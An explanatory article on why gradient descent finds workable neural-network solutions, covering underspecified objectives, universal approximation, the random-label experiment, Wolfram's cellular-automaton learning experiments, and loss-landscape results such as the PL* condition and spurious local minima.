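# Why gradient-based training finds workable solutions: underspecified objectives and very expressive function classes

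## What does training ask for, and why do so many answers meet the demand?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs numbers, such as scores for "cat" and "dog". Training is the search for weights that make the outputs right on a collection of examples. Nearly all of today's networks, including language models, get their weights from gradient-based training, in which a computer starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps. Most of these steps slightly reduce the errors on the examples.

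It is not obvious that gradient-based training should work, because a network can have billions of weights, each step uses only the local slope of the error, and nobody specifies what a good network should look like inside. One explanation is that low error on the examples is a weak requirement and a big network can compute an enormous variety of functions, so a great many weight settings meet the requirement and the search needs to find only one. How much this explains depends on what "many" means, which is easiest to see in very small models.

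### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The basic unit of a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and one more weight as an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and their outputs are the inputs to the next layer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that without the bend in the activation function, a stack of layers collapses into a single linear map.

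A network with fixed weights maps each input to an output, and "function" here means that mapping. The architecture (the number of layers and units, and how they connect) determines the function class, which is the set of all functions the network can compute as its weights vary.

The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. For numerical predictions the usual choice is the squared difference between output and right answer, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one update, which Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, gives in symbols and which in words is:

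new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows, so subtracting a small multiple of it from the weights lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes much less computation than using the full dataset.

The model f(x) = abx has two weights, a and b. If its only training example is x = 1 with a correct output of 2, the loss is (ab − 2)². When training starts at a = b = 1, the output is 1 and the loss is 1. The gradient is −2 for each weight, so a step size of 0.1 moves both weights up to 1.2. The output is now 1.44 and the loss is about 0.31. One more step gives weights of about 1.33, an output of 1.78 and a loss of about 0.05.

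People want a network that works on new data, because the training examples already come with answers. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard procedure as two steps: fit the model to one set of data, then judge it on new data from the same process, called test data. Performance on the test data is called generalisation.

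A solution is any weight setting that brings the training loss down to the required level. A network is overparameterised if it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, as abx does, with two weights for one example. The image classifiers of the 2010s were heavily overparameterised. Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that many large language models, which train on vast amounts of text, are not. An argument based on counting weights therefore does not automatically apply to large language models.

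### Many weight settings, one function

The solutions of the abx problem are all the pairs (a, b) with ab = 2, such as (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, ½) and (−1, −2). There are infinitely many, and on a graph they form two curved branches. Every pair computes the same function, f(x) = 2x. They all give 14 at x = 7, for example, and you couldn't distinguish them by testing them on any data.

Real networks have many redundancies of this kind, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue them in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. With two linear layers in a row, multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the second layer's by its inverse leaves the output unchanged; a and b are the one-by-one case. With ReLU, the output also stays the same if a unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by a positive factor and its outgoing weights are divided by that factor. Units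 in a layer can also swap places if they keep their connections, so a layer of 512 units has 512! equivalent orderings, a number with 1,167 digits. For tanh networks, mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, two weight settings of the same architecture agree on every input only if they differ by reordering units and flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of some units. This result doesn't carry over to ReLU networks, where rescaling also preserves the output.

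Some of the many solutions differ only in the order of their units, so they behave identically. Reordering copies the failures too, so a huge number of equivalent solutions does not by itself make training more likely to find one.

### Many functions, one data set

Suppose we fit the curve y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² to two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The first point forces w₀ = 0 and the second forces w₁ + w₂ = 1, so w₂ can take any value. Since w₁ = 1 − w₂, the prediction at x = 2 is 2w₁ + 4w₂ = 2 + 2w₂.

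| w₂ | Function | Training loss | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2x − x² | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | x | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | x² | 0 | 4 |
| 49 | 49x² − 48x | 0 | 100 |

Any prediction is possible without increasing the training loss. The solutions form a one-dimensional set, as they do for abx, but moving along this line changes the prediction at every x except 0 and 1, whereas moving along the abx curve changes no predictions. Zhao and colleagues draw the same distinction for networks in general, between weight changes that preserve the output on all inputs and those that preserve it only on a given batch of data.

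This freedom makes an objective underspecified. A third point, such as (2, 4), would fix w₂ at 1, but adding a cubic term to the model would restore the freedom. More generally, Wilson notes that a linear model with more weights than examples can fit the data exactly in infinitely many ways.

Infinitely many functions minimise the training loss. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes how classical learning theory dealt with this by restricting the candidate functions until only one solution remained. In the example above, allowing only straight lines forces w₂ to be 0. Modern practice instead uses very large function classes, so which fit training finds depends on something other than the loss, such as the architecture, the starting weights or the path that gradient descent takes.

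### How much can a network represent?

The basic result about the size of these classes is universal approximation. With enough hidden units, a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can stay within any chosen tolerance of any continuous target function across a closed, bounded region, provided its activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. Berzal (2026) collects the proofs in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*. George Cybenko and Ken-ichi Funahashi independently covered S-shaped activations, Hornik extended the result to a wider family, and Leshno showed that "not a polynomial" is the exact condition.

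For one input, Zhao gives a simple construction that shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the target on the interval from 0 to 1 never has a slope steeper than 2, as with x², and the tolerance is 0.01. The construction cuts the interval into 200 strips and puts a hidden unit at each boundary between strips. Each unit outputs 0 to the left of its boundary and 1 to the right, and the network multiplies that output by the amount the target has changed since the previous boundary. The sum is a staircase that at every point equals the target's value at the last boundary, which is off by at most 0.01. Smooth activations can approximate the steps.

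With ten inputs instead of one, the same recipe needs 200¹⁰ cells, about 10²³, for an equally fine grid. Andrew Barron proved a better bound for functions with limited fine-grained variation. With H hidden units, the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√H, however many inputs there are. Universal approximation alone gives no such bound. Berzal notes that it also leaves open how many units a given accuracy takes, whether gradient descent will find the right weights, and whether a network trained on finite data will do well on new data. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) presents cases where stable, accurate networks provably exist but standard algorithms fail to compute them.

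A result about finite lists of examples is more informative about how many solutions exist. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can match any labels on n distinct examples with d input numbers each. The proof uses d weights to project the examples onto a line, so that each becomes a distinct number. Another n weights place a threshold just below each number, with one ReLU unit per threshold. Each unit outputs zero for every example below its threshold, so one can set the remaining n output weights in order, starting from the lowest number. The first weight makes the first example right, the second corrects the second example without changing the first, and so on.

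For 50,000 colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, with one output number each, the formula gives 102,352 weights. The smallest network in the same paper's experiments had about twelve times as many.

### The random-label experiment

Classical theory gave a reason to worry about such numbers. Its central guarantee, as Belkin presents it, is that test loss exceeds training loss by at most roughly √(capacity / n), where n is the number of training examples and capacity measures the richness of the function class. The guarantee is empty when capacity is as large as n. The practical advice was to choose a class of moderate size, and a popular textbook warned that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". But practitioners had noticed that neural networks did not behave this way. In 1995, the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterised networks did not overfit.

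Zhang and colleagues added an experiment, presented at a conference in 2017, that made the conflict hard to avoid. They copied CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and replaced each label in the copy with one drawn at random from the ten classes. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "airplane", and it would keep that label throughout training. Because the new labels had no relation to the images, a network could fit them only by memorizing all 50,000. They trained the same networks on both versions with the same settings.

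The four networks were scaled-down versions of two well-known image classifiers, Inception and AlexNet, along with two plain networks with layers of 512 units. In the runs below, the researchers switched off weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random alteration of the images, both of which are usually used to reduce overfitting. With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data.

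| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing would score 10%. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training data perfectly, but test error rose steadily with the share of randomised labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any change to its settings.

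The two runs used the same architecture, number of weights, number of examples and training algorithm, yet test accuracy for Inception differed by 76 percentage points. Those factors alone therefore cannot explain the good result, because the same explanation would apply to the bad one. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is defined by how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Here it is close to its maximum, so the resulting bound guarantees only that the error will not exceed 100%. The implication, as Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) put it in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, is that training performance may reveal "nothing at all" about test performance.

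Wilson makes a good case that the episode has been oversold. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of statistical model, reproduces the experiment with partly randomised labels, and a high-order polynomial roughly does too if it has a penalty that grows with the power of x. Some long-standing theory also still applies. PAC-Bayes bounds, for instance, depend on how strongly a learner favours the function it ends up with, not on how many functions it could have produced. One such bound guarantees, with 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of weights. So the experiment refuted one family of explanations, not the whole of learning theory. But the surviving explanations all rely on a preference among the solutions, so they still require an account of where a trained network's preference comes from.

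### What an explanation has to cover

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that whatever makes training easy cannot be what makes the result generalise, because training was easy on the random labels too. The abundance of solutions therefore does not explain both why training is easy and why the result generalises.

Even a huge number of solutions may be unreachable by small downhill steps from a random start, so their existence doesn't explain why gradient descent finds one. Neither universal approximation nor the 2n + d theorem explains this, and the weights in the latter come from a direct calculation rather than gradient descent.

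Training finds solutions that work on new data, even though solutions that fail on new data also exist. Anyone could make a bad one by training on the true labels for the training images together with wrong labels for the test images. Researchers disagree about how common bad solutions are. Vardi writes that most solutions do not generalise well, while Wilson holds that those that do generalise take up a far larger share of weight space than those that don't.

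A good test score covers only inputs like those in the training data, so networks with equal scores may behave differently on other inputs. The curves with w₂ = 0 and w₂ = 49 are equally good on the training points, and only an input such as x = 2 separates them. Such inputs are easy to find when a model has three weights, but nobody has a list of them for two solutions with a million weights.

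## What does the comparison with a wall of irregular stones claim?

A network with a million weights is too large to take in by looking at it, so the physicist Stephen Wolfram built learning systems small enough to draw in full. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024), he argues that even simple programs can do an enormous variety of things, and that training picks out pieces of computation that happen to give the right results rather than constructing a mechanism for the task.

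Near the end, he compares two ways to build a wall. One is to make bricks of a shape that is certain to fit, and the other is to fit together whatever stones are lying around as well as possible. Both walls stand up, but the second has its particular pattern only because those stones happened to be there. He repeated the comparison in an interview with the podcast network TWiT. According to TWiT's summary, *Stephen Wolfram on the Future of Machine Learning*, he added that the stone method suits tasks where a roughly right answer will do.

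Much of the comparison restates the idea that a weak requirement and an expressive function class leave plenty of solutions. Wolfram also claims that the solutions training finds will usually have no design a person could follow. He attributes the variety of stones to what he calls computational irreducibility. His evidence is a series of small experiments.

### Learning by switching one cell at a time

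Wolfram starts with an ordinary network of about 100 weights, trained on a function of one variable with a few jumps, and simplifies the network in stages. The network still learns when each unit takes input from only two others, and a trained network still works after he rounds its weights to a limited set of values. He then stops using numerical weights.

The replacement comes from cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change colour in steps. A rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Normally all cells follow the same rule at every step. In Wolfram's "rule arrays", each cell at each step has its own choice of rule, so the choices form a grid with one row per step, and they play the part of the weights. His first example uses two rules, numbered 4 and 146. With 1 for black and 0 for white, they are:

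| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The system begins with one black cell, and the target is a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps before every cell turns white. The search switches the rule at one random position, runs the grid again and checks the lifetime. It keeps the switch if the lifetime is at least as close to 50 as before, and undoes it otherwise. The search easily reaches 50. The lifetime stays level for long stretches while harmless switches accumulate, and then it jumps.

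Different runs end with different grids. A few are simple, but most produce a complicated pattern that happens to die on time. Wolfram notes that a person could solve the problem by placing a single cell of rule 146. As the table shows, a lone black cell under rule 4 stays black and its neighbours stay white, so the pattern doesn't change. If the black cell's position has rule 146 at step 50, the cell turns white and the pattern dies. The random search normally doesn't find this solution.

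Many grids contain the tidy solution. A grid 101 cells wide has 5,050 positions over 50 steps, and the solution fixes the rule at only 150 of them, the black cell and its two neighbours at each step. At the other 4,900, the neighbourhood is all white and both rules leave the cell white, so either rule will do. That makes 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ grids with exactly the same behaviour. But they are only one in 2¹⁵⁰ of all grids, or about one in 10⁴⁵, so a random search is very unlikely to find one unless something steers it there.

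Even simpler rules work. In another set of grids, each cell has two inputs and computes either AND (black if both inputs are black) or XOR (black if exactly one is). In one run with a target lifetime of 30, the search tried 1,705 switches, which Wolfram calls mutations. It kept 780 of them in building the final grid and discarded the rest.

The grids can also learn the function with jumps. The position of a single black cell in the first row represents x, and that of the black cell in the last row represents the answer. The loss is the total distance between the grid's answers and the correct ones over a set of examples. After 50,000 mutations the grid came close to the target function, and other runs nearly always succeeded too, again with different grids. Wolfram also tried a network whose connections either pass a signal on or flip it, and whose units take a majority vote. It learned the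 function completely in 1,000 mutations. He stresses that almost any rich system can learn, but the fiftyfold difference suggests that the choice of system greatly affects how long learning takes.

For a few small logical functions, he compared the grids that the search found with a designed one. To design it, he wrote the function as a formula in AND and XOR and laid the formula out on a grid, where a reader can follow the calculation. The designed grid was much larger than those from the search. He also used a solver to find the smallest grids that compute the function, and they were just as hard to read as those from the search. So the mess comes partly from packing a calculation into little space, and not only from random search.

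### Computational irreducibility and its two jobs

Some processes have shortcuts that let us predict the outcome without running every step. For example, a lone black cell under rule 4 will still be a lone black cell after a million steps. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no such shortcut exists, so that finding the outcome takes about as much work as running the process. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (March 2024), he describes this as being unable to "jump ahead".

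Irreducibility first has to explain why the stones vary. If simple rules produced only simple behaviour, there would be few kinds of stone to choose from. Wolfram argues that very simple rules often produce intricate behaviour, so some of that behaviour will match almost any modest target.

A search that accepts only harmless or helpful changes could get stuck at a point where every available change makes things worse. Wolfram argues that there is almost always some way out, because changes in an irreducible system have effects that are as good as random. The same unpredictability makes the results fragile. When he ran a trained grid on every possible first row, not just those with one black cell, the most common result was an all-white last row, which represents no answer. The next most common were two of the function's correct values.

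Wolfram bases his conclusion that these systems are irreducible on a broader thesis, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that all processes above a very low threshold perform computations of equal sophistication. In *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View* (May 2017), he wrote of this principle that "It might not be true."

### Why did the best change lead to a dead end?

Random mutation wastes many attempts, so Wolfram also tried something closer to gradient descent. At each step he tested every possible single switch and made the one that improved the result most. This worked for the lifetime problem, and it found an orderly solution when it started from a uniform grid. On the function with jumps, the search soon got stuck from almost any starting grid and never found a satisfactory solution.

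The slope is not the only thing that differs, so this doesn't show that following the steepest slope is a bad idea. Suppose the model is f(x) = abx again, but the correct output at x = 1 is now 7 and the weights must be whole numbers that change by 1 at a time. At a = 2 and b = 4, the output is 8 and the loss is 1. The four possible changes give outputs of 4, 12, 6 and 10. The best is 6, which also has a loss of 1, and the best change from there leads back to 8. The search alternates between these two outputs forever, although a = 1 and b = 7 would give exactly 7.

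The whole-number search fails at that point because its steps are too big. With continuous weights, the search can take smaller steps and doesn't get stuck there. The gradient is 8 for a and 4 for b, so a step size of 0.01 gives a = 1.92 and b = 3.96. The output is then about 7.60, and the loss has fallen to 0.36.

Another difference Wolfram points to is that his procedure tests each switch separately, which doesn't show what several switches would do together. For very small changes to continuous weights, the separate effects add up, so the gradient is enough to predict the effect of moving all the weights at once. Calculating the gradient also takes far less computation. Testing every switch in an n by n grid takes about n⁴ operations, or 100 million for a 100 by 100 grid, and the search repeats this at every step. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, gets the slopes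 for all the weights together by working backwards from the output and reusing intermediate results.

In continuous networks, a search by random mutation and selection amounts to gradient descent plus noise when the mutations are very small. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a search that adds a small random number to every weight and keeps the change if the loss doesn't rise. When the changes are small enough, the loss around the current weights is nearly a tilted plane. About half of the mutations go uphill and are rejected. The sideways parts of the accepted ones cancel out on average, leaving a downhill movement of about 0.4σ per attempt, where σ is the typical change to one weight. Simulations with shallow and deep networks showed the same correspondence with gradient descent for mutations that were small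 but finite.

This also shows how inefficient random search is. With a million weights, a typical mutation moves the network 1,000σ through weight space, and on average only 0.4σ of that is downhill.

The proof doesn't cover Wolfram's grids, because switching a cell from rule 4 to rule 146 is not a small change. His experiments show that a system can learn without gradients or continuous weights, and that always taking the best single switch can fail where random switching succeeds. They don't show that gradient descent should get stuck in a continuous network, or explain why it usually doesn't, since random search in a grid and gradient descent may avoid getting stuck for different reasons.

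### Is irreducibility needed?

Wolfram writes of processes that "we can expect to be" irreducible, but he did not measure irreducibility in any of these systems. There are also reasons to doubt that the expectation adds much support to the argument.

The concept of irreducibility is hard to apply. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, call the definition somewhat loose because it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. They fall back on a definition based on what happens as the number of steps goes to infinity, so a grid that is 50 steps deep can't be irreducible in that sense.

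The two rules in Wolfram's first example are also easy to predict on their own when they start from one black cell. Rule 4 leaves the cell where it is. Rule 146 produces the pattern of odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, and a quick calculation with binary digits gives the colour of any cell without running the earlier steps. Any unpredictability in the grids must come from the way the rules are mixed.

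Rule 146 looks random when it starts from an irregular row, but parts of its behaviour still have a shortcut. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells in threes and call a group black only if all three cells are black. Three steps of rule 146 then correspond exactly to one step of rule 128, a very simple rule under which black regions shrink steadily from their edges. They found similar simplifications for 240 of the 256 rules in this family, although some discard very little detail. The result shows that complicated pictures are weak evidence that no shortcut exists, but it doesn't prove that the mixed grids are predictable, because it applies only to automata that use one rule throughout.

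The more serious problem is that search can succeed without any irreducibility. For example, gradient descent with a suitable step size finds one of the many exact fits of an overparameterised linear model. This computation is reducible, because a textbook formula gives the answer directly.

Irregular behaviour doesn't guarantee success. The search that always took the best switch got stuck on the same kind of grid where random mutation succeeded. In 1985 Wolfram tried a design in which each column of the grid keeps one rule from top to bottom, and it did not show the learning he sees now. He concludes that choosing a rule for each column is not enough, at least for problems like these. The adjustable parts of a system apparently have to give enough control over the outcome, however complicated the system's behaviour is.

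A simpler explanation fits all of these results. The system can compute many functions, many grids meet the target, and many switches do no harm, so a search that accepts harmless switches can keep going until it finds a useful one. Rules 4 and 146 agree on four of the eight neighbourhoods, which guarantees a supply of harmless switches whether or not the system's behaviour is irreducible. Wolfram's experiments don't show that irreducibility also helps, because they don't compare predictable and unpredictable systems with equally many settings and functions to see whether the unpredictable ones learn more easily.

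The models are also tiny, and their main task is to compute a function of one variable. Wolfram built a minimal transformer, the type of network behind language models, and trained it by mutation to continue a sequence of numbers. It continued a sine wave but failed on a more complicated curve. None of the models learned to classify photographs or predict text, so they provide little evidence about why trained networks do well on new photographs or text.

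### Later arguments on both sides

Wolfram has since produced better evidence for one part of his case, the abundance of solutions. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026), he examined all of the roughly 4 billion Turing machines with four internal states and two symbols. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols as it moves along a tape. More than 9 million of these machines, about 0.2%, correctly add 1 to any number. A few hundred random draws would therefore usually be enough to find one, though adding 1 is a very simple task.

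Other machines only appear to do it. One gives the right answer for every number up to 62, then gives the wrong answer, 72, for 63. If the training examples had stopped at 62, this machine would have had zero loss. Wolfram says that neural networks, which he describes as built from "lumps of irreducible computation", can likewise always behave in ways nobody expected. He also thinks training will almost never produce an understandable mechanism.

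His earlier essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025) is less stark. He repeats that irreducible computation inside a network matters and that the network's architectural details mostly don't. But he also writes that networks form "emergent concepts", which appear as clusters in a layer's activity across many different inputs. He regards these as pockets of reducibility, meaning regularities that do allow a shortcut, and thinks current networks may contain millions of them. If so, networks are somewhat more regular than the comparison with a wall of irregular stones suggests.

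Many machine learning theorists are more optimistic about finding general laws. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory is already emerging, similar in kind to the branches of mechanics in physics. For example, with the right scaling of a network's settings, the best step size hardly changes as its layers get wider, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one. Their view is closer to Wolfram's than the title suggests. Wolfram accepts that large systems show smooth overall regularities, such as the curve of the loss during training, but doubts that these reveal much about how a network processes information. Simon and colleagues aim mainly at overall statistics and say that a theory shouldn't try to describe everything.

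They differ more on why training works. Wolfram argues that almost any rich system will work, because rich systems are all alike in what they can compute. Simon and colleagues agree that a preference for simple functions and the large number of weights are probably important, but they expect the full answer to depend on specific properties of deep networks and natural data.

Some of the evidence that Simon and colleagues collect doesn't fit the wall comparison well. Diffusion models are image generators that turn random noise into pictures. When researchers gave the same noise to diffusion models with quite different architectures, the pictures came out nearly identical. If the result depended mostly on which stones were available, builders with different stones should have built different walls. In this case the training data, or something the architectures have in common, must have determined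 most of the result. Simon and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how widely trained networks resemble one another, and that for internal activity the answer depends on how one measures similarity.

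## Why does gradient descent not get stuck on the way down?

Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights, so it stops wherever the slope is zero. Researchers once feared it would usually stop at a bad local minimum, a point where every small change raises the loss even though much better weights exist. This can happen even in a model with a single weight, a. Suppose the model outputs a³ − 3a and the correct output is 5. The loss ½(a³ − 3a − 5)² is zero at a ≈ 2.28, but small downhill steps from a = −1.5 end at a = −1, where the loss is 4.5.

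### Counting dimensions

Unlike this model, overparameterised networks have more weights than numbers to fit. The parabola through two points had three weights and a one-dimensional line of solutions, and the same counting applies in general. Each number the network has to fit gives one equation, which normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions. With M weights and n fitted numbers, where M > n, the solutions form a surface of dimension M − n instead of isolated points. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this for smooth activation functions, though the proof may need an arbitrarily small change to the training data to remove coincidences.

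Fitting a classifier's ten outputs exactly for each of 50,000 images means matching 500,000 numbers. The small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights, so the solutions would form a surface of 1,149,402 dimensions. At a typical point on such a surface, the loss curves upward in 500,000 directions and is flat in all the others.

The theorem allows the surface to be empty, but Cooper showed that solutions exist when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, or 50,000 units for CIFAR10. Real networks are usually much narrower, and *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) describes their regime as the hardest for theory. In the random-label experiment, layers of 512 units were enough, which suggests that solutions appear at much smaller widths than 50,000.

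The count also leaves out the shape of the loss away from the solutions. Suppose we add a second weight, b, to the one-weight model, and b has no effect on the output. The solutions now form a line, as the count predicts, but the trap at a = −1 also becomes a line, and gradient descent still ends in it. Extra weights help only if they can change the outputs in useful ways.

### Saddle points

A point with zero slope need not be a minimum. It can be a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as height does around the top of a mountain pass. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points are the main obstacle in large problems and that local minima matter much less.

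At a local minimum, the loss has to curve upward in every direction. If a fair coin toss decided whether each direction curved up or down, a point with zero gradient would be a minimum in 1 of 1,024 cases in 10 dimensions, and almost never in 1,000 dimensions. The curvatures in a real network aren't independent coin tosses, so this calculation gives a reason to expect many saddle points but doesn't prove that bad minima are absent.

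Saddle points still slow training. Dauphin and colleagues point out that they are surrounded by plateaus of high loss, where progress can be so slow that the search appears to have reached a local minimum.

### The tangent kernel and the PL* condition

To prove that gradient descent won't get stuck at a high loss, one has to show that the slope is steep wherever the loss is high. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2021) does this using the tangent kernel.

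The slopes of the n outputs with respect to the M weights form a table J, with one row per output and one column per weight. The tangent kernel is the n × n table K = JJᵀ. Its entry for outputs i and j is the sum, over all weights, of the product of their slopes. This entry measures how much a step that raises one output along its own slope also changes the other.

The smallest eigenvalue of K is zero exactly when there is a combination of output changes that no small step can produce. If the remaining errors match that combination, the slope of the loss is zero even though the loss is not. In the one-weight model, K is (3a² − 3)², which is zero at the trap.

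Let r be the list of errors, so that the loss is L = ½‖r‖². By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is Jᵀr. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least μ, then

‖gradient‖² = rᵀJJᵀr = rᵀKr ≥ μ‖r‖² = 2μL

The PL* condition, named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz, is usually written ½‖gradient‖² ≥ μL, where L is the loss. Where it holds with a positive μ, the gradient can be zero only if the loss is zero, so there are no saddles and no minima with a loss above zero.

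The condition also gives a speed. In continuous time, which is the limit of very small steps, the weights move at a rate equal to minus the gradient, and the loss changes at a rate of minus the squared length of the gradient. Therefore

dL/dt = −‖gradient‖² ≤ −2μL, which gives L(t) ≤ L(0)e^(−2μt)

The same inequality limits how far the weights travel to ‖r(0)‖/√μ, where r(0) is the list of errors at the start, so the condition has to hold only within that distance of the starting weights. Liu and colleagues prove similar results for ordinary gradient descent and SGD with small enough steps.

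Spare weights matter because K has n rows, one for each fitted number, but its rank can't exceed M, the number of weights. If M is less than n, K's smallest eigenvalue is always zero. If M is greater than n, Liu and colleagues expect the weight settings where that eigenvalue is zero to form a set with M − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the whole weight space, so the gap grows by one with each extra weight. This count again describes the typical case, and it fails when a weight has no effect on the output.

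### A worked case with two weights

For the abx model, the loss is L = ½(ab − 2)². The output ab has derivative b with respect to a and derivative a with respect to b, so the tangent kernel is a² + b². It is zero only at a = b = 0, where the loss is 2.

That point is a saddle because the loss falls along a = b, where the product becomes positive, and rises along a = −b, where the product becomes negative.

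When a = b = 1 at the start, the loss is ½ and the kernel is 2. Both weights grow towards √2 and the kernel rises towards 4, so the kernel stays at or above μ = 2 for the whole path. The formula then guarantees a loss of at most 0.0092 at time 1. The exact loss is lower, at 0.0006, because the kernel is above 2 for nearly all of that time.

Training is much slower when it starts close to the saddle. From a = b = 0.01, the kernel is 0.0002, and by time 1 the loss has fallen only from 2 to 1.99. The loss drops quickly only after about time 2, once the weights have grown.

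Continuous descent leads to the saddle only from a start exactly on the line a = −b, and a random start has zero probability of landing on that line. Descent keeps a² − b² constant because a² and b² change at the same rate. The kernel a² + b² is always at least |a² − b²|, so any start where a and b differ in absolute value has a positive μ and reaches a solution. Starts with a = b also reach a solution, unless both are zero.

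This works even though the loss landscape isn't convex. In a convex landscape, the loss at the midpoint between two solutions can't be higher than at the solutions. Here (1, 2) and (2, 1) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (1.5, 1.5) gives an output of 2.25 and a loss of about 0.03. The curve of solutions bends everywhere, so the loss also rises between neighbouring solutions, however close they are. Liu and colleagues argue that this is normal for overparameterised models and that convexity is therefore the wrong tool for analysing them.

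### What very wide networks guarantee

In a real network, simple algebra isn't enough to track the smallest eigenvalue of K during training. Liu and colleagues get around this by using very wide hidden layers. At random starting weights, the smallest eigenvalue is above zero with high probability, unless the training data are degenerate. In a wide network, K hardly changes within a region of fixed size around the starting weights. If the layers are wide enough for that region to contain the whole training path, PL* holds along the path and gradient descent converges to a solution exponentially fast.

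The kernel hardly changes because training spreads the movement across many weights. If the weight vector has to move a Euclidean distance of 1 and a million weights contribute equally, each one moves by only 0.001.

The proof requires an enormous width, which grows in proportion to the number of training examples and to the radius of the region raised to the power 6H + 2, where H is the number of hidden layers. With three hidden layers, that power is 20, so doubling the radius multiplies the required width by about a million. The proof also assumes smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, although Liu and colleagues expect the result to hold for ReLU too.

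The kernel of a practical network changes during training. If it stayed fixed, training would only change how much the network relies on the features supplied by its random starting weights. But the hidden units of a practical image classifier start as random filters and end up responding to edges, textures and parts of objects, so the kernel changes a lot. Classifiers also usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so no region of fixed size contains a zero-loss solution.

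A constant kernel is sufficient for fast descent but not necessary. Liu and colleagues show that applying a nonlinear function to a wide network's output makes its kernel vary, but PL* still holds. For models with too much data to fit exactly, including many language models, they propose a weaker condition that requires steep slopes only while the loss is above some threshold. Descent then reaches the threshold exponentially fast. They conjecture that many large systems behave this way until training stops, but the wide-network proofs don't establish this for networks of practical width.

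### Small networks do have bad minima

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a case where a perfect solution is known to exist. They built a target network that sums the outputs of several ReLU neurons whose incoming weight vectors are perpendicular to each other. They then trained a second network of the same form to reproduce the target's outputs. The loss was averaged over a Gaussian distribution of inputs rather than a finite sample, so limited data could not affect the results.

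They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each combination of sizes, and used exact arithmetic to verify that the runs that got stuck were close to true local minima.

| Neurons in the target | Runs stuck, same number of neurons | Runs stuck, one extra neuron | Runs stuck, two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% | 0% |
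| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

When the trained and target networks each had 20 neurons, 94% of runs got stuck. With six neurons in each, three of 1,000 runs got stuck, all at the same kind of point. Five neurons had each nearly matched a different target neuron but also pointed slightly towards the sixth target. The remaining neuron pointed partly away from that sixth target. Any small correction to one neuron increased the total error.

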